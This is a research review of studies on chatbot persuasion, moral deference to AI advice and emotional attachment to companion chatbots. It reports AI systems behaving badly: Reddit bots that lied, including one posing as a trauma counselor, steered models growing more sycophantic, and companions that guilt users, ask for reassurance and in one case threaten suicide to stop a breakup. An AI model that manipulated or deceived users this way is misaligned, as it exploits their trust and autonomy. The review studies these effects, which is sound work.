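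Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, and guesses that AI's overall persuasive ability lies between that of an ordinary person and an ordinary professional. The experiments are stronger evidence about what happens once a conversation starts, but they don't show how often conversations would start.

### When the user starts the conversation

People who use a chatbot every day already give it their attention. Adam Johnson spent hours on his ballot with ChatGPT without a campaign texting him first, compared with seven minutes in the petition experiments. On this view, the failure of campaign texts is weak evidence about chatbots that people already talk to.

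Linch describes an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and ask others to change it. The accounts were more persuasive than about 98 percent of human users. But they lied freely, with one posing as a trauma counselor, so the result doesn't show what an honest chatbot could do. The result also concerns stated opinions rather than actions.

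The closest test of daily use gives a much less alarming result. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a custom chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, the second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

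Even a daily user has to want to talk about the political issue, and most people rarely do. Fewer than 4 percent of the conversations in Zu's public collections touched on politics. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracy, because chatbots can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

That conclusion applies best to a chatbot that slips politics into conversations about other subjects. It applies less well to Johnson, or to anyone else who asks for voting advice, because they bring up politics themselves. The hidden persuasion also went against each participant's existing view, so the experiment tested conversion, not mobilization. A chatbot that reminded people to act on what they already believed might have had a larger effect, or none.

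### Measuring votes

No published field experiment appears to measure how chatbot conversations affect actual votes. Vote choice is especially hard to study because the ballot is secret, but American states record who voted, so researchers could measure turnout without relying on what people say they did.

A direct test would follow consenting users of a general-purpose chatbot through an election. For a random half, the chatbot would mention registration deadlines and polling day when the user brought up a cause they cared about. Another group should get the same reminders by ordinary text message, since a reminder may work whoever sends it. Researchers could check turnout records and compare people who had confided in the chatbot for months with people who had barely used it. Those two groups wouldn't be randomly assigned, so researchers could also switch off the chatbot's memory for some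 randomly chosen users.

If half of the control group votes, the experiment would need roughly 39,000 people per group to detect a difference of one percentage point in turnout, though data on their past voting would reduce that number. Only an AI company, or researchers working with one, could easily run an experiment that large. Petition signatures would be easier to study, and a first version could repeat the petition experiments with people's own chatbots, without paying them to talk.

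## Taking a chatbot's word on moral questions

The experiments on political persuasion didn't measure how many people would adopt a position just because a chatbot named it. Psychologists have come closer to measuring this with moral questions, such as whether to keep a promise that has become expensive. Most political choices also involve a moral question. People already ask chatbots for moral verdicts, and Sharma and colleagues found that users rarely challenge them.

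### Taking the reasons away

Suppose a man agrees to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then finds he could get $300 online. A chatbot tells him to take the $300, and he does. If he was deferring to the chatbot, he would probably have done the same without hearing its reasons. Researchers can therefore test for deference by giving people the same recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. The absurd reasons show whether deference has a limit, because someone who defers blindly would follow the advice anyway.

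Landes and colleagues ran this test as the last of three studies in Britain. The first two varied the adviser instead. In the first, 189 people read six everyday dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice that GPT-4o wrote in favor of either the selfish or the generous choice. Some participants believed the advice came from ChatGPT, and others believed it came from a man with a PhD in philosophy. They then used a 100-point scale to mark what should be done. Those who got selfish advice answered about 13 points closer to the selfish end than those who got generous advice.

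Attributing the advice to a philosopher rather than ChatGPT made no detectable difference to how persuasive it was, even though participants rated the philosopher as more reliable (58 points out of 100, compared with 51 for ChatGPT) and, when the advice was generous, as more trustworthy. A study this small could have missed a difference of about ten points between the two sources, so it is only weak evidence that they were equally persuasive.

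In the second study, 490 people answered a dilemma and then tried a system called AdviceAI, which was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to give either useful or useless advice. When one participant asked how to deal with teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plants. Participants rated the useless version's advice 71 points lower than the useful version's. Everyone then saw the same sensible advice about their original dilemma and answered the dilemma again.

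The poor record didn't reduce the influence of that advice. Selfish and generous advice pushed people's answers 24 points apart among those who had used the good version and 29 points apart among those who had used the bad one. The difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance.

The third study, with 663 people, kept the useful version of AdviceAI, gave all participants selfish advice, and varied the reasons. The version without reasons recommended selling the laptop for more money and then restated the dilemma to make the text equally long. The absurd version warned that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200, and cited the predictions of fortune-telling squirrels.

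The recommendation alone moved answers about 7 points toward the selfish choice, and adding good reasons did not detectably increase the effect. Absurd reasons moved answers about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer one answer at a time, going along with a piece of advice once they have checked that it seems good enough. The researchers did not predict the reversal in their preregistration, so that result needs to be replicated.

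The evidence that good reasons add nothing is also weaker than it first appears. Judging by the study's averages, advice with good reasons moved people by roughly 10 points, compared with 7 for a recommendation without reasons. That difference could be due to chance or to a real effect.

Participants may also have deferred less than the result suggests. People already knew why $300 is better than $200, and a recommendation without reasons may have just made them think harder about that. The study had no group that reread the dilemma and answered again without a recommendation, so it didn't measure how much people change their minds just by reconsidering.

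### A harder dilemma

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), by Sebastian Krügel and colleagues, describes a similar test in which 1,269 Americans faced a much less comfortable choice. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save several people from a runaway trolley is to push one man off a bridge into its path. Participants read advice for or against pushing him, with or without an argument.

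When the advice came with an argument, 70 percent of participants advised to push agreed with pushing, compared with 27 percent of those advised against it. Without an argument, the figures were 77 and 23 percent. Adding an argument didn't increase the advice's influence and may have reduced it. *Justification optional*, the version published in 2026, reports that participants were no more willing to accept reasoned advice when they thought it came from a human moral adviser.

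Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice offers people an easy way out of a dilemma. Landes and colleagues give a somewhat different explanation, in which people check that advice is good enough because they want a decent answer without much work. Someone facing the footbridge dilemma may instead want to stop thinking about it altogether. If relief is the main motive, we would expect people to defer most on the questions they find most painful, such as assisted dying, rather than on boring ones.

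Wolff's (2026) dissertation, *What Should (A)I Do?*, also treats advice as a shortcut that saves effort. In all four of its studies, human and AI advice had about the same influence. When participants got conflicting advice from a human and an AI, they based their decision on its content and how helpful it seemed, not on which adviser gave it. In another study, advice often changed decisions people had already made.

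In Wolff's first study, advice to respect a moral rule, such as the rule against killing, reliably affected people's choices, but advice to sacrifice someone for the greater good had little effect.

### When a bare answer isn't enough

Unexplained advice did much worse in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026). The study adapted a classic psychology experiment in which a participant hears several people give the same wrong answer before giving their own. In Russia, 165 participants answered 18 moral dilemmas, both aloud and on a private form. Some joined a video call with six actors, others heard a robotic voice they believed was an AI, and a control group heard nobody else's answers. In one of the AI groups, the voice added a sentence or two of justification, such as an appeal to minimizing harm. On 12 dilemmas, the actors or the voice gave answers that went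 against generally accepted moral norms.

The AI that explained its answers influenced participants about as much as the human majority did. The AI that only gave answers influenced them 0.8 standard deviations less, which is a large difference. But each group had only about 40 people, and the paper describes its measure of conformity inconsistently, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

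More than half of the spoken answers in the human group didn't match what the participants wrote privately, compared with less than 3 percent in either AI group. People apparently went along with the actors while privately disagreeing. The researchers think those who followed the explained AI had changed their minds, although they didn't check whether the change lasted.

The difference in advice may explain why this experiment seems to contradict the other two. Selling a laptop to the highest bidder is a bit selfish but ordinary. In the Russian experiment, the answers were meant to sound wrong, and people who heard them without an explanation often assumed the AI had malfunctioned. One called it a "soulless machine", and others thought it needed more training. A justification may have made a strange answer seem like a position someone could hold. If so, both results fit the idea that people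 defer to advice after a quick check, and that only strange advice needs reasons to pass it.

The footbridge result fits this explanation less well, because pushing a man to his death is also a shocking recommendation, and most participants who got it without an argument agreed with it. But these participants judged only one dilemma, while the Russian participants heard one strange answer after another and had more reason to think something was wrong. An experiment could test this by varying both how strange the advice is and whether it comes with reasons.

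### What people say about AI advisers

People consistently say that they don't want moral advice from a machine. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for the general tendency to distrust an algorithm more than a human who performs no better. For example, people lose confidence in a statistical model faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett (2025) found the same aversion to moral advice from AI in four preregistered studies with 2,604 people in total. In the first, 1,008 people in Britain considered dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding a group of people in hiding. They then read identical advice from either a human expert or an AI. They trusted the AI less, were less willing to rely on it for other issues, and would blame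 someone more for following its advice. Even participants who agreed with the AI were less confident that they would agree with their adviser again than those who agreed with the human, seemingly because they suspected the AI's good advice was a fluke.

What people say about trust is a poor guide to what they do with the advice. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a study by Claessens and colleagues of 6,896 people in 12 countries, found both patterns in the same participants. They trusted human advisers more but still tended to adjust their judgments toward the AI's advice. In an earlier experiment by Krügel and colleagues, 80 percent of participants said the advice they read had not influenced them, but their answers leaned toward it, according to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*

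One reason for the gap may be that people asked about trust judge the adviser in general, while people given a dilemma judge whether one particular answer seems right. Someone can consistently think that AI is a bad moral authority and that it is right about the laptop. Another possible reason, suggested by the 80 percent figure, is that many people don't notice the influence. Someone who has forgotten how unsure they were before reading the advice will think they held their view all along.

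Distrust may still affect whether people ask for advice. These experiments gave participants advice whether or not they wanted it. Most of the Americans in Verasight's poll were uncomfortable with letting a chatbot help them choose a candidate, and many of them will probably never ask. The experiments suggest that their discomfort would do little to protect them if they did.

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied how people choose an adviser. They used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people in the United States and Britain, then showed them three AI advisers' answers to eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser argued from the participant's own values and recommended what those values favored. Another recommended the same choice but argued from a competing value. The third argued from the participant's values but recommended the opposite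 choice, and participants chose it most often, 40 percent of the time. People may therefore care about an adviser's reasons when deciding whom to ask, even if those reasons have little effect on whether they follow the answer.

Park and colleagues also asked about new tasks, such as responding to an apology or screening job candidates. Participants refused all three advisers in 12 percent of cases when they would only consult one, 27 percent when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38 percent when it would act for them. People with the strongest preferences between the competing values were more likely to refuse. For drafting, they refused in 41 percent of cases, compared with 16 percent for people with the weakest preferences. The tasks were hypothetical, and refusing had no consequences.

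### Is it wrong to defer on moral questions?

It seems normal to take a physicist's word about phases of matter, but many people find it strange to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend said so. Philosophers have debated this difference since before chatbots existed.

Alison Hills uses a case like this in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Eleanor enjoys eating meat, asks a reliable friend about it and accepts the friend's word that it is wrong. Hills allows that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she lacks moral understanding, a grasp of why it is wrong. Hills describes this understanding as a set of abilities, including explaining the reasons in one's own words and reaching the right conclusion about a similar case. Someone who understands why eating meat is wrong could work out what follows for leather or eggs, but Eleanor would have to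 ask her friend again.

Hills thinks understanding matters because a good person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right, and can justify it to others. Robert Howell makes a related argument in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2014), which imagines an app that answers any moral question. Even if the app were completely reliable, its user's new belief might lack the connections to feelings, motives and other beliefs that it would have in a virtuous person.

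Neither argument rules out asking a chatbot. A good argument is just as good from an unreliable source, because the listener can judge it independently. Landes and colleagues therefore see nothing wrong with using a language model's reasons, and object only to relying on its verdict. But their participants seem to have relied mostly on the verdict.

In *The Puzzle of Pure Moral Deference* (2009) and later work, Sarah McGrath considers why moral experts are hard to identify. Someone who can't forecast the weather can still check a forecaster's record by looking outside, but there is no similar check on a moral adviser. The obvious test, whether the adviser's past verdicts seem right, relies on the same judgment the person hoped to improve by asking.

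In *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014), David Enoch considers a friend whose judgment about whether particular wars are justified has proved better than his own. He argues that other people usually suffer when someone acts wrongly, so if deferring to the friend would make a wrong action less likely, refusing to defer exposes those people to extra risk.

Suppose someone gets this kind of question right 60 percent of the time and the friend does 80 percent of the time. If they rely on their own judgment instead of the friend's, they double their risk of acting wrongly, from 20 to 40 percent. Wanting to understand the issue for oneself is a poor excuse for taking that extra risk. Enoch agrees that people who defer miss something valuable, but he denies that this makes deferring wrong.

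His argument works only if the adviser is more reliable and the person has good grounds for thinking so, which brings back McGrath's problem. A partial solution is to look back at old disagreements. If a person keeps concluding, after long reflection, that the friend was right, that is some evidence that the friend has better judgment. A chatbot user could do the same, but the evidence would be weaker if the chatbot had influenced the user's reflection without the user noticing.

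Enoch's argument also doesn't defend how people deferred in the second British study. Participants who had seen AdviceAI recommend interpretive dance had good evidence that it was unreliable, but its advice influenced them as much as everyone else. If they were deferring, it wasn't because the adviser had proved better than them.

### Applying this to a vote

A vote depends on both facts and values. For example, a ballot measure might raise property taxes to pay for homeless shelters. A voter can reasonably take an expert's word on the factual questions, such as how much the average owner would pay and whether shelters would reduce the number of people sleeping outside. But how much it is fair to ask owners to pay is a moral question, and Hills's objection applies to it.

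Voting advice applications largely separate facts from value judgments. They present the parties' positions, and the voter decides how much each issue matters. A chatbot that simply names a party has also weighted the issues, at least in effect, so a voter who takes its word defers to it on both facts and values.

Voters can reduce this problem by supplying the values themselves, as ChatGPT invited Adam Johnson to do and as Mia Taylor did when she decided to keep the Republican out. They then defer to the chatbot mainly on facts. Hills would have much less reason to object to this than to a voter who uploads a ballot and copies the answers.

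Enoch's argument assumes that there is a right answer and that the adviser is better at finding it. The argument may seem especially strong for voting, because other citizens bear most of the consequences of a bad vote. Some theorists of democracy think elections are partly a way to find good policies, and on that view a poor judge of policy has a reason to defer. Others think elections exist mainly to give each citizen's own judgment equal weight. If they are right, a citizen who lets an adviser make the value judgment defeats much of the purpose of voting, even if the adviser is wise.

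The closest experimental evidence on political values comes from Wise and colleagues' defense spending study. People tended to move toward a chatbot's position when its framing fit their politics. When it didn't fit, many strengthened their original view, including a third of conservatives who talked with the chatbot that favored cuts and over half of liberals who talked with the one that favored increases. These shares are uncertain because the study was exploratory and its analysis left out 178 of the 514 people recruited. The results suggest that people with firm views check advice against their values.

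Together with the refusals in Park and colleagues' study, this suggests that voters are more likely to defer when they have no firm view, as in many contests for judge or school board. However, nobody appears to have run the reasons test on a vote. Researchers could do so by recommending a candidate in an unfamiliar race and giving good reasons, absurd reasons or none.

Reasons might matter more in such a test than they did for the laptop. A moral dilemma usually includes all the facts a person needs, but a voter may know nothing about the candidates, so reasons would supply information as well as arguments. This could also explain why the number of factual claims predicted persuasion so well in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, while good reasons added so little here. If a recommendation without reasons still worked as well as one with reasons in an unfamiliar race, that would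 be much stronger evidence of political deference than any of the moral experiments provide.

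## How people become attached to a chatbot

In most of the experiments so far, participants talked for a few minutes to a chatbot they had never used. Outside experiments, some people talk to the same chatbot for months and come to treat it as a friend. Researchers have begun to measure how common this is and to test what causes it.

### How many people use a chatbot for company

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional reasons vary widely because surveys measure different things. In February 2026, 4 percent of American adults said they used chatbots for companionship and 10 percent for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026).

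In May, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University surveyed 1,000 adults who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of those surveyed, 31 percent considered their chatbot a friend, and another 15 percent said the relationship was "more complicated" than that. The center's report, *The Rise of AI Companions*, puts such users at 27 percent of American adults, so about 8 percent of all American adults would call a chatbot a friend. Of those surveyed, 39 percent had told an AI things they would not tell other people, and 53 percent turned to it for advice on difficult situations with others.

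Most AI companionship happens on general assistants. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed a sample of 2,028 British adults that matched the census on age, gender and race. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, though only 8 percent did so weekly and 4 percent daily. Sixty-eight percent (apparently of these users, not the whole sample) had used a general assistant such as ChatGPT for this, and 5 percent had used a dedicated companion product. In *AI Companions*, Linthicum and six co-authors (2026) therefore describe companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category".

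A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33 percent had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). In most countries, those with an AI companion were more likely to give the relationship a medium rating than a high or low one. Ninety-three percent of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

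A 2025 survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media found a much higher figure for American teenagers, 72 percent. According to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025), the survey defined companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want" and counted tools like ChatGPT. A teenager who chats with ChatGPT about homework could plausibly have said yes. This definition probably explains more of the difference from Gallup's 33 percent than the choice of countries does, because young Americans were among the least interested in AI in Gallup's survey.

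### A dial for warmth

Surveys can't show whether a chatbot's behavior causes attachment, because people choose their own chatbots. Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by building a chatbot with adjustable warmth and randomly assigning people to different settings.

They made the adjustment with a steering vector. As a language model processes a message, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations, which shape what the model writes next. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the replies in a particular direction:

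steered activations = original activations + λ · v

Here v is the steering vector and λ is the setting on the dial. To find v, the researchers had language models generate thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one formal. They then trained v so that adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the formal ones more likely.

At λ = 0, the model, Meta's Llama 3.1, behaved as usual. At +1 it was strongly relationship-seeking, with replies that contained humor, expressions of feeling, claims of life experience, personal disclosures and signs of investment in the user. At −1 it was cold and formal.

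A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler than steering the model, but users can undo it by asking for a different style. When the researchers simulated such requests, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

The dial also changed how sycophantic the model was, not only how warm. The model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37 percent at λ = −1.5 to 89 percent at λ = +1.5, though the main experiment used a somewhat narrower range of λ. Some of the effects on participants could therefore have come from the chatbot agreeing with them more.

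In the main experiment, participants had a conversation of five to ten minutes with an AI every weekday for four weeks in spring 2025. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of five settings from −1 to +1, to emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. In the policy debates, participants chose from 25 topics and the AI argued in favor of the policy. Another 1,506 people from the same recruitment pool had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

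### Less liking, more attachment

After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people liked the relationship-seeking models less than they had at first and the relationship-avoiding ones more. They didn't find the relationship-seeking models any more helpful.

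Attachment followed a different course. Participants rated it every Friday, also on 100-point scales, and relationship-seeking models scored higher than relationship-avoiding ones on every measure:

| Measure | What participants rated | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distress | Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Perceived understanding | Feeling connected and understood, and that the AI was aware of their thoughts and feelings | +10.3 points |
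| Reliance | Wishing to discuss problems or decisions with the AI between sessions, and having used its information or acted on its advice | +2.7 points |
| Self-disclosure | Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 points |

These differences come from comparing warm models with deliberately cold ones. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28 on the same dial, so a person choosing between two ordinary chatbots would probably see smaller differences.

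Separation distress rose over the month, mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Their feeling of being understood fell by nearly 2 points a week, and somewhat faster with the warm models. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern in addiction research, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

About 23 percent of participants became sadder about being separated from the AI while liking it less. Relationship-seeking models produced roughly one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people who used them instead of relationship-avoiding ones. The figure was one for every 11 when people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model were compared with people who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding one. But the main classification depended only on whether each person's ratings trended up or down, so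 it would include people whose feelings barely changed and isn't an estimate of how many became addicted.

To get evidence that didn't depend on ratings, the researchers also told participants at the end that the servers would shut down, and let them either say goodbye to the AI or leave immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra money, yet 44 percent did it. The odds were twice as high as among people who had only one session, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the longer or shorter study. Warm models didn't clearly get more goodbyes than cold ones on average, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Some of them regretted it, and about 16 percent felt more negative toward that version afterwards.

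Attachment peaked at the moderate setting of +0.5 and was lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that extreme warmth puts people off, much as an almost human robot can seem creepy. Commercial models may be moving toward the setting that produces the most attachment. Across 100 models from 2023 to 2025, relationship-seeking rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale.

Participants clearly noticed when the model had memory, but surprisingly, this had no detectable effect on how likeable, engaging or helpful they found it. Memory made the AI seem only 3 points more like a friend than a tool, compared with 14 points for warmth. Warmth even made models without memory seem more personalized. However, the memory consisted of summaries of short conversations over one month, so a chatbot that can recall years of someone's life might have a larger effect.

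Warm models improved participants' mood right after a conversation, but after four weeks they had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing. People who discussed emotional topics ended with very slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy. Comparison with the single-session group suggests that the policy debates did people some good, rather than that the emotional conversations harmed them.

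### Acting on the chatbot's advice

Of the four attachment measures, reliance is the most relevant to political judgment because it includes acting on the chatbot's recommendations. Warmth increased reliance by 2.7 points, which was one of its smallest effects and only just statistically significant. The measure combines two questions, so the increase could mean that people acted on more advice, or just that they wished they could talk to the AI more often.

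The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the model's warmth did. Emotional conversations raised reliance by 8.6 points compared with policy debates, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth.

One explanation is that people come to depend on a chatbot that helps them with personal problems. Another is that emotional conversations produce advice that is easier to use. Someone can act within days on a suggestion to call their sister, but a debate about tax policy gives them little to do in that time. The lower reliance in the policy group therefore doesn't show that people would be more cautious about a chatbot's advice on how to vote. The researchers also tested whether the chatbots could change participants' moral judgments and charitable donations, and plan to report those results separately.

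### People who already have a companion

Kirk and colleagues assigned participants their chatbots. People who seek out a companion may become attached for other reasons. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI to find out how they became attached.

One proposal is that attachment develops in steps. A user first sees the companion as able to think, plan and act, then starts to feel a bond like friendship, then engages with it more and discloses more to it, and finally becomes attached or dependent. Survey answers fit this order better than one in which engagement and disclosure come before the bond. But each person was surveyed only once, so the survey can't rule out that attachment comes first and leads people to see more of a mind in the companion.

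The researchers then invited some of these users to chat once a week with Study Bot, a plain version of GPT-4.1 with instructions to listen and reply briefly. After the first chat, the 110 participants already rated it much like their own companion on many measures. Their ratings dropped in the second week but recovered in the third and fourth. Participants' views of their own companion also predicted their views of Study Bot, so they seem to have brought expectations from one chatbot to the other.

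If attachment can transfer that easily, a companion user who opens a general assistant to ask about an election may bring some of that attachment along. The evidence is still thin. Only 84 people remained by the fourth week, and those who disliked Study Bot may have been more likely to quit, which could explain part of the recovery. Even then, people felt a clearly weaker bond with Study Bot than with their own companion.

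### Chatbots that make it hard to leave

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chats. Six had used general assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

The companions ended nearly every reply with a question that kept the conversation going, and many also asked for reassurance. When a man told his ChatGPT companion that he was tired of studying, it said it worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved. A woman who had decided to delete Replika had second thoughts after its farewell message. On another app, a woman used up her free messages quarrelling with her AI boyfriend and had to pay to make up with him. In the most extreme case, a Character.AI companion threatened suicide when its user tried to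 break up with it.

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) had already proposed that a companion's separation anxiety and its tendency to make users feel protective could reduce people's autonomy, and called for experiments to test this. The interviews include examples of both traits. Chen and Hiniker regard such behavior as deceptive design that serves the company at the user's expense. This seems right about the effect of the quarrels that led to a paywall, but interviews with users can't show what a company intended. The suicide threat came from a character that another user had based on a mentally ill character in a book, so the model may have been continuing the role.

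One participant told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard, and it replied that retreating was a smart way to protect herself. She said this made her trust it more and ask for its judgment more often. Another participant turned to her companion because she could count on it to take her side against her boyfriend. In both cases, the companion's agreement seems to have encouraged the user to rely on it, although the questions were personal rather than political.

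The study can't estimate how common any of this is, because it had 16 participants, some of whom had posted publicly about their relationships. Participants also chose which parts of their chats to share.

### Whether attachment harms people

Larger studies have found links between companion use and poor wellbeing. For *The Rise of AI Companions: How Human-Chatbot Relationships Influence Well-Being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users and analyzed more than 4,000 chat sessions that 244 of them donated. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* reports that some people felt worse after opening up to chatbots about personal issues. In Gallup's survey, too, young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier. But loneliness may have led them to the chatbot, and Gallup's researchers warn that their data can't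 show whether it did.

Randomized trials can separate the two explanations. Chen and Hiniker cite one in which, for some groups, a relationship with an AI companion took time and energy away from relationships with people. Kirk and colleagues measured loneliness and social connection and found that neither got worse, but their participants talked to the AI for at most ten minutes a day.

Linthicum and co-authors reviewed the evidence in September 2026, after a workshop that Stanford organized with Anthropic, where two of the seven authors work. They list benefits, such as reduced loneliness and a safe place to practice social skills, and the risks of dependency, isolation and manipulation. They conclude that the net effect is still an open question. A Virginia legislative commission, in its *Supplementary Report* (2026), finds little evidence that particular design features cause emotional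 or relational harm across the population, but growing evidence that the two are correlated.

That judgment about harm is compatible with Kirk and colleagues' results. Their experiment is good evidence that designing a chatbot to be warm causes ordinary adults to become attached to it. It found no lasting effect of warmth on wellbeing, good or bad, though four weeks may be too short to reveal one. Linthicum and co-authors call for longer studies of users, and note that the companies hold much of the real-world data researchers would need.

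## Whether attachment makes people accept a chatbot's political views

A warm chatbot can make people attached to it, and a conversation with a chatbot can change political opinions, but neither finding shows that attached users are more likely to accept a chatbot's political views. To test that directly, researchers would randomly assign people to a chatbot that builds a bond or to a plain one, let them talk to it for several weeks, and then have both chatbots recommend the same candidate or policy. No published study appears to have done this.

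Kirk and colleagues came closest to testing this. Some of their participants debated policy with warm or cold chatbots for four weeks, but the paper reports results on attachment, wellbeing and beliefs about AI, not opinions on the policies. Kalla's eight-week experiment studied hidden persuasion but didn't vary how warm the chatbot was. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a longitudinal dataset of persuasive conversations between people and AI. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalized language models affect people over time, treats attachment and political persuasion as separate lines of research. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* suggests that companions may influence behavior more because they can adapt to a user's personality and tastes, but doesn't test this.

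### What a direct test would need

Researchers would first ask participants about many political issues to learn where each person has a firm view and where they have none. Participants would then talk with their chatbot every weekday about their own lives and, once a week, about a political issue they already care about. Three or four weeks should be enough, since the companion users whom Hwang and colleagues studied viewed a new chatbot much as they viewed their own by the third week. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) cites evidence that people form a relationship with a chatbot after about a week of regular use. That trial assigned people to use the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days, and could serve as a model for this phase.

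At the end, every participant would get an identically worded recommendation on a new subject. If people who had used the warm chatbot accepted it more often, the difference would have to come from the preceding weeks, not from tone or arguments. Half of the recommendations would come without reasons, since an effect that doesn't depend on reasons looks like deference. Some participants would get the recommendation from a chatbot they had never used, to test whether using the warm chatbot had just made them more trusting of AI in general.

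The experiment would also need a warm chatbot that agrees with users no more often than the plain one does. The method Kirk and colleagues used raised sycophancy along with warmth, so an experiment using it couldn't separate the effect of attachment from the effect of a month of agreement.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Warm models raised sadness about separation by only 6 points out of 100 compared with cold ones. Suppose this much extra attachment made people 3 percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation that half of them would have accepted anyway. Researchers would need about 4,400 people in each group to detect the difference reliably, but Kirk and colleagues had 2,028 in total. Invented candidates would be safer than real ones because participants wouldn't get arbitrary advice about a real vote. However, participants might care less about the choice.

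Attachment to a chatbot could steer users toward political positions they would otherwise reject. It could instead mostly confirm what they already think, because companions tend to agree with their users. Or it could make users defer to the chatbot only where they have no view, as in many local races.

| Prediction | Existing views after a month of ordinary conversation | Recommendation against a firm view | Recommendation in an unfamiliar race |
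|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment steers | No particular change | Attached users accept it more often | Attached users accept it more often |
| Attachment confirms | More extreme and more certain | Attached users accept it no more often | Little difference |
| Attachment matters only without a view | No particular change | No difference | Attached users accept it more often |

### A friendly tone is not enough

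The idea that attachment influences people has some support from ordinary use. In the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues analyzed, signs of distorted beliefs and actions were more common where attachment was stronger, though the same model rated both. Experiments on warmth give the idea less support.

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) describe an experiment with 407 people in Britain. Participants read about Harborview, an invented city that planned to build automatic flood barriers. Experts had identified risks in the project and recommended setting money aside for them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the recommended budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and gave their decision and rating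 again.

Every version of the assistant used the same arguments. The warm versions added a greeting, praise such as "Great question" and emojis. Some versions related their explanations to the participant's work, studies or hobbies, which the researchers call contextualization. The plain assistant, with neither feature, reduced confidence in the experts the most. Adding only warmth or only contextualization made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive, but with both it was roughly as persuasive as the plain version.

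The researchers suggest that the plain assistant may have seemed cold but competent, which suits a question about flood risk. Warmth and contextualization also changed the length and readability of the answers. When the researchers adjusted for those differences, the separate effects of the two were no longer statistically significant, so the safest conclusion is that warmth did not help.

Warmth made no detectable difference to decisions either. Of the participants who had first approved the budget, between 54 and 60 percent rejected it after talking to the assistant, depending on the version. Only 9.5 percent of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it, so the assistant's arguments probably caused most of the switching. Each version had only about 70 initial approvers, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points between versions.

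Yazan and colleagues also measured participants' trust in the assistant's competence and their emotional trust, which is closer to feeling comfortable relying on it. Participants who trusted its competence more tended to lose more confidence in the experts. After controlling for trust in competence, those with more emotional trust tended to lose less. The second result fits poorly with the idea that an emotional bond makes people easier to influence. However, the researchers measured trust after the decision, so they can't tell whether it caused either difference.

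In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 804 Americans imagined being in a personal dispute and read an AI's reply. Here too, a warm, humanlike style made no detectable difference to how the advice affected people's judgments of who was in the right.

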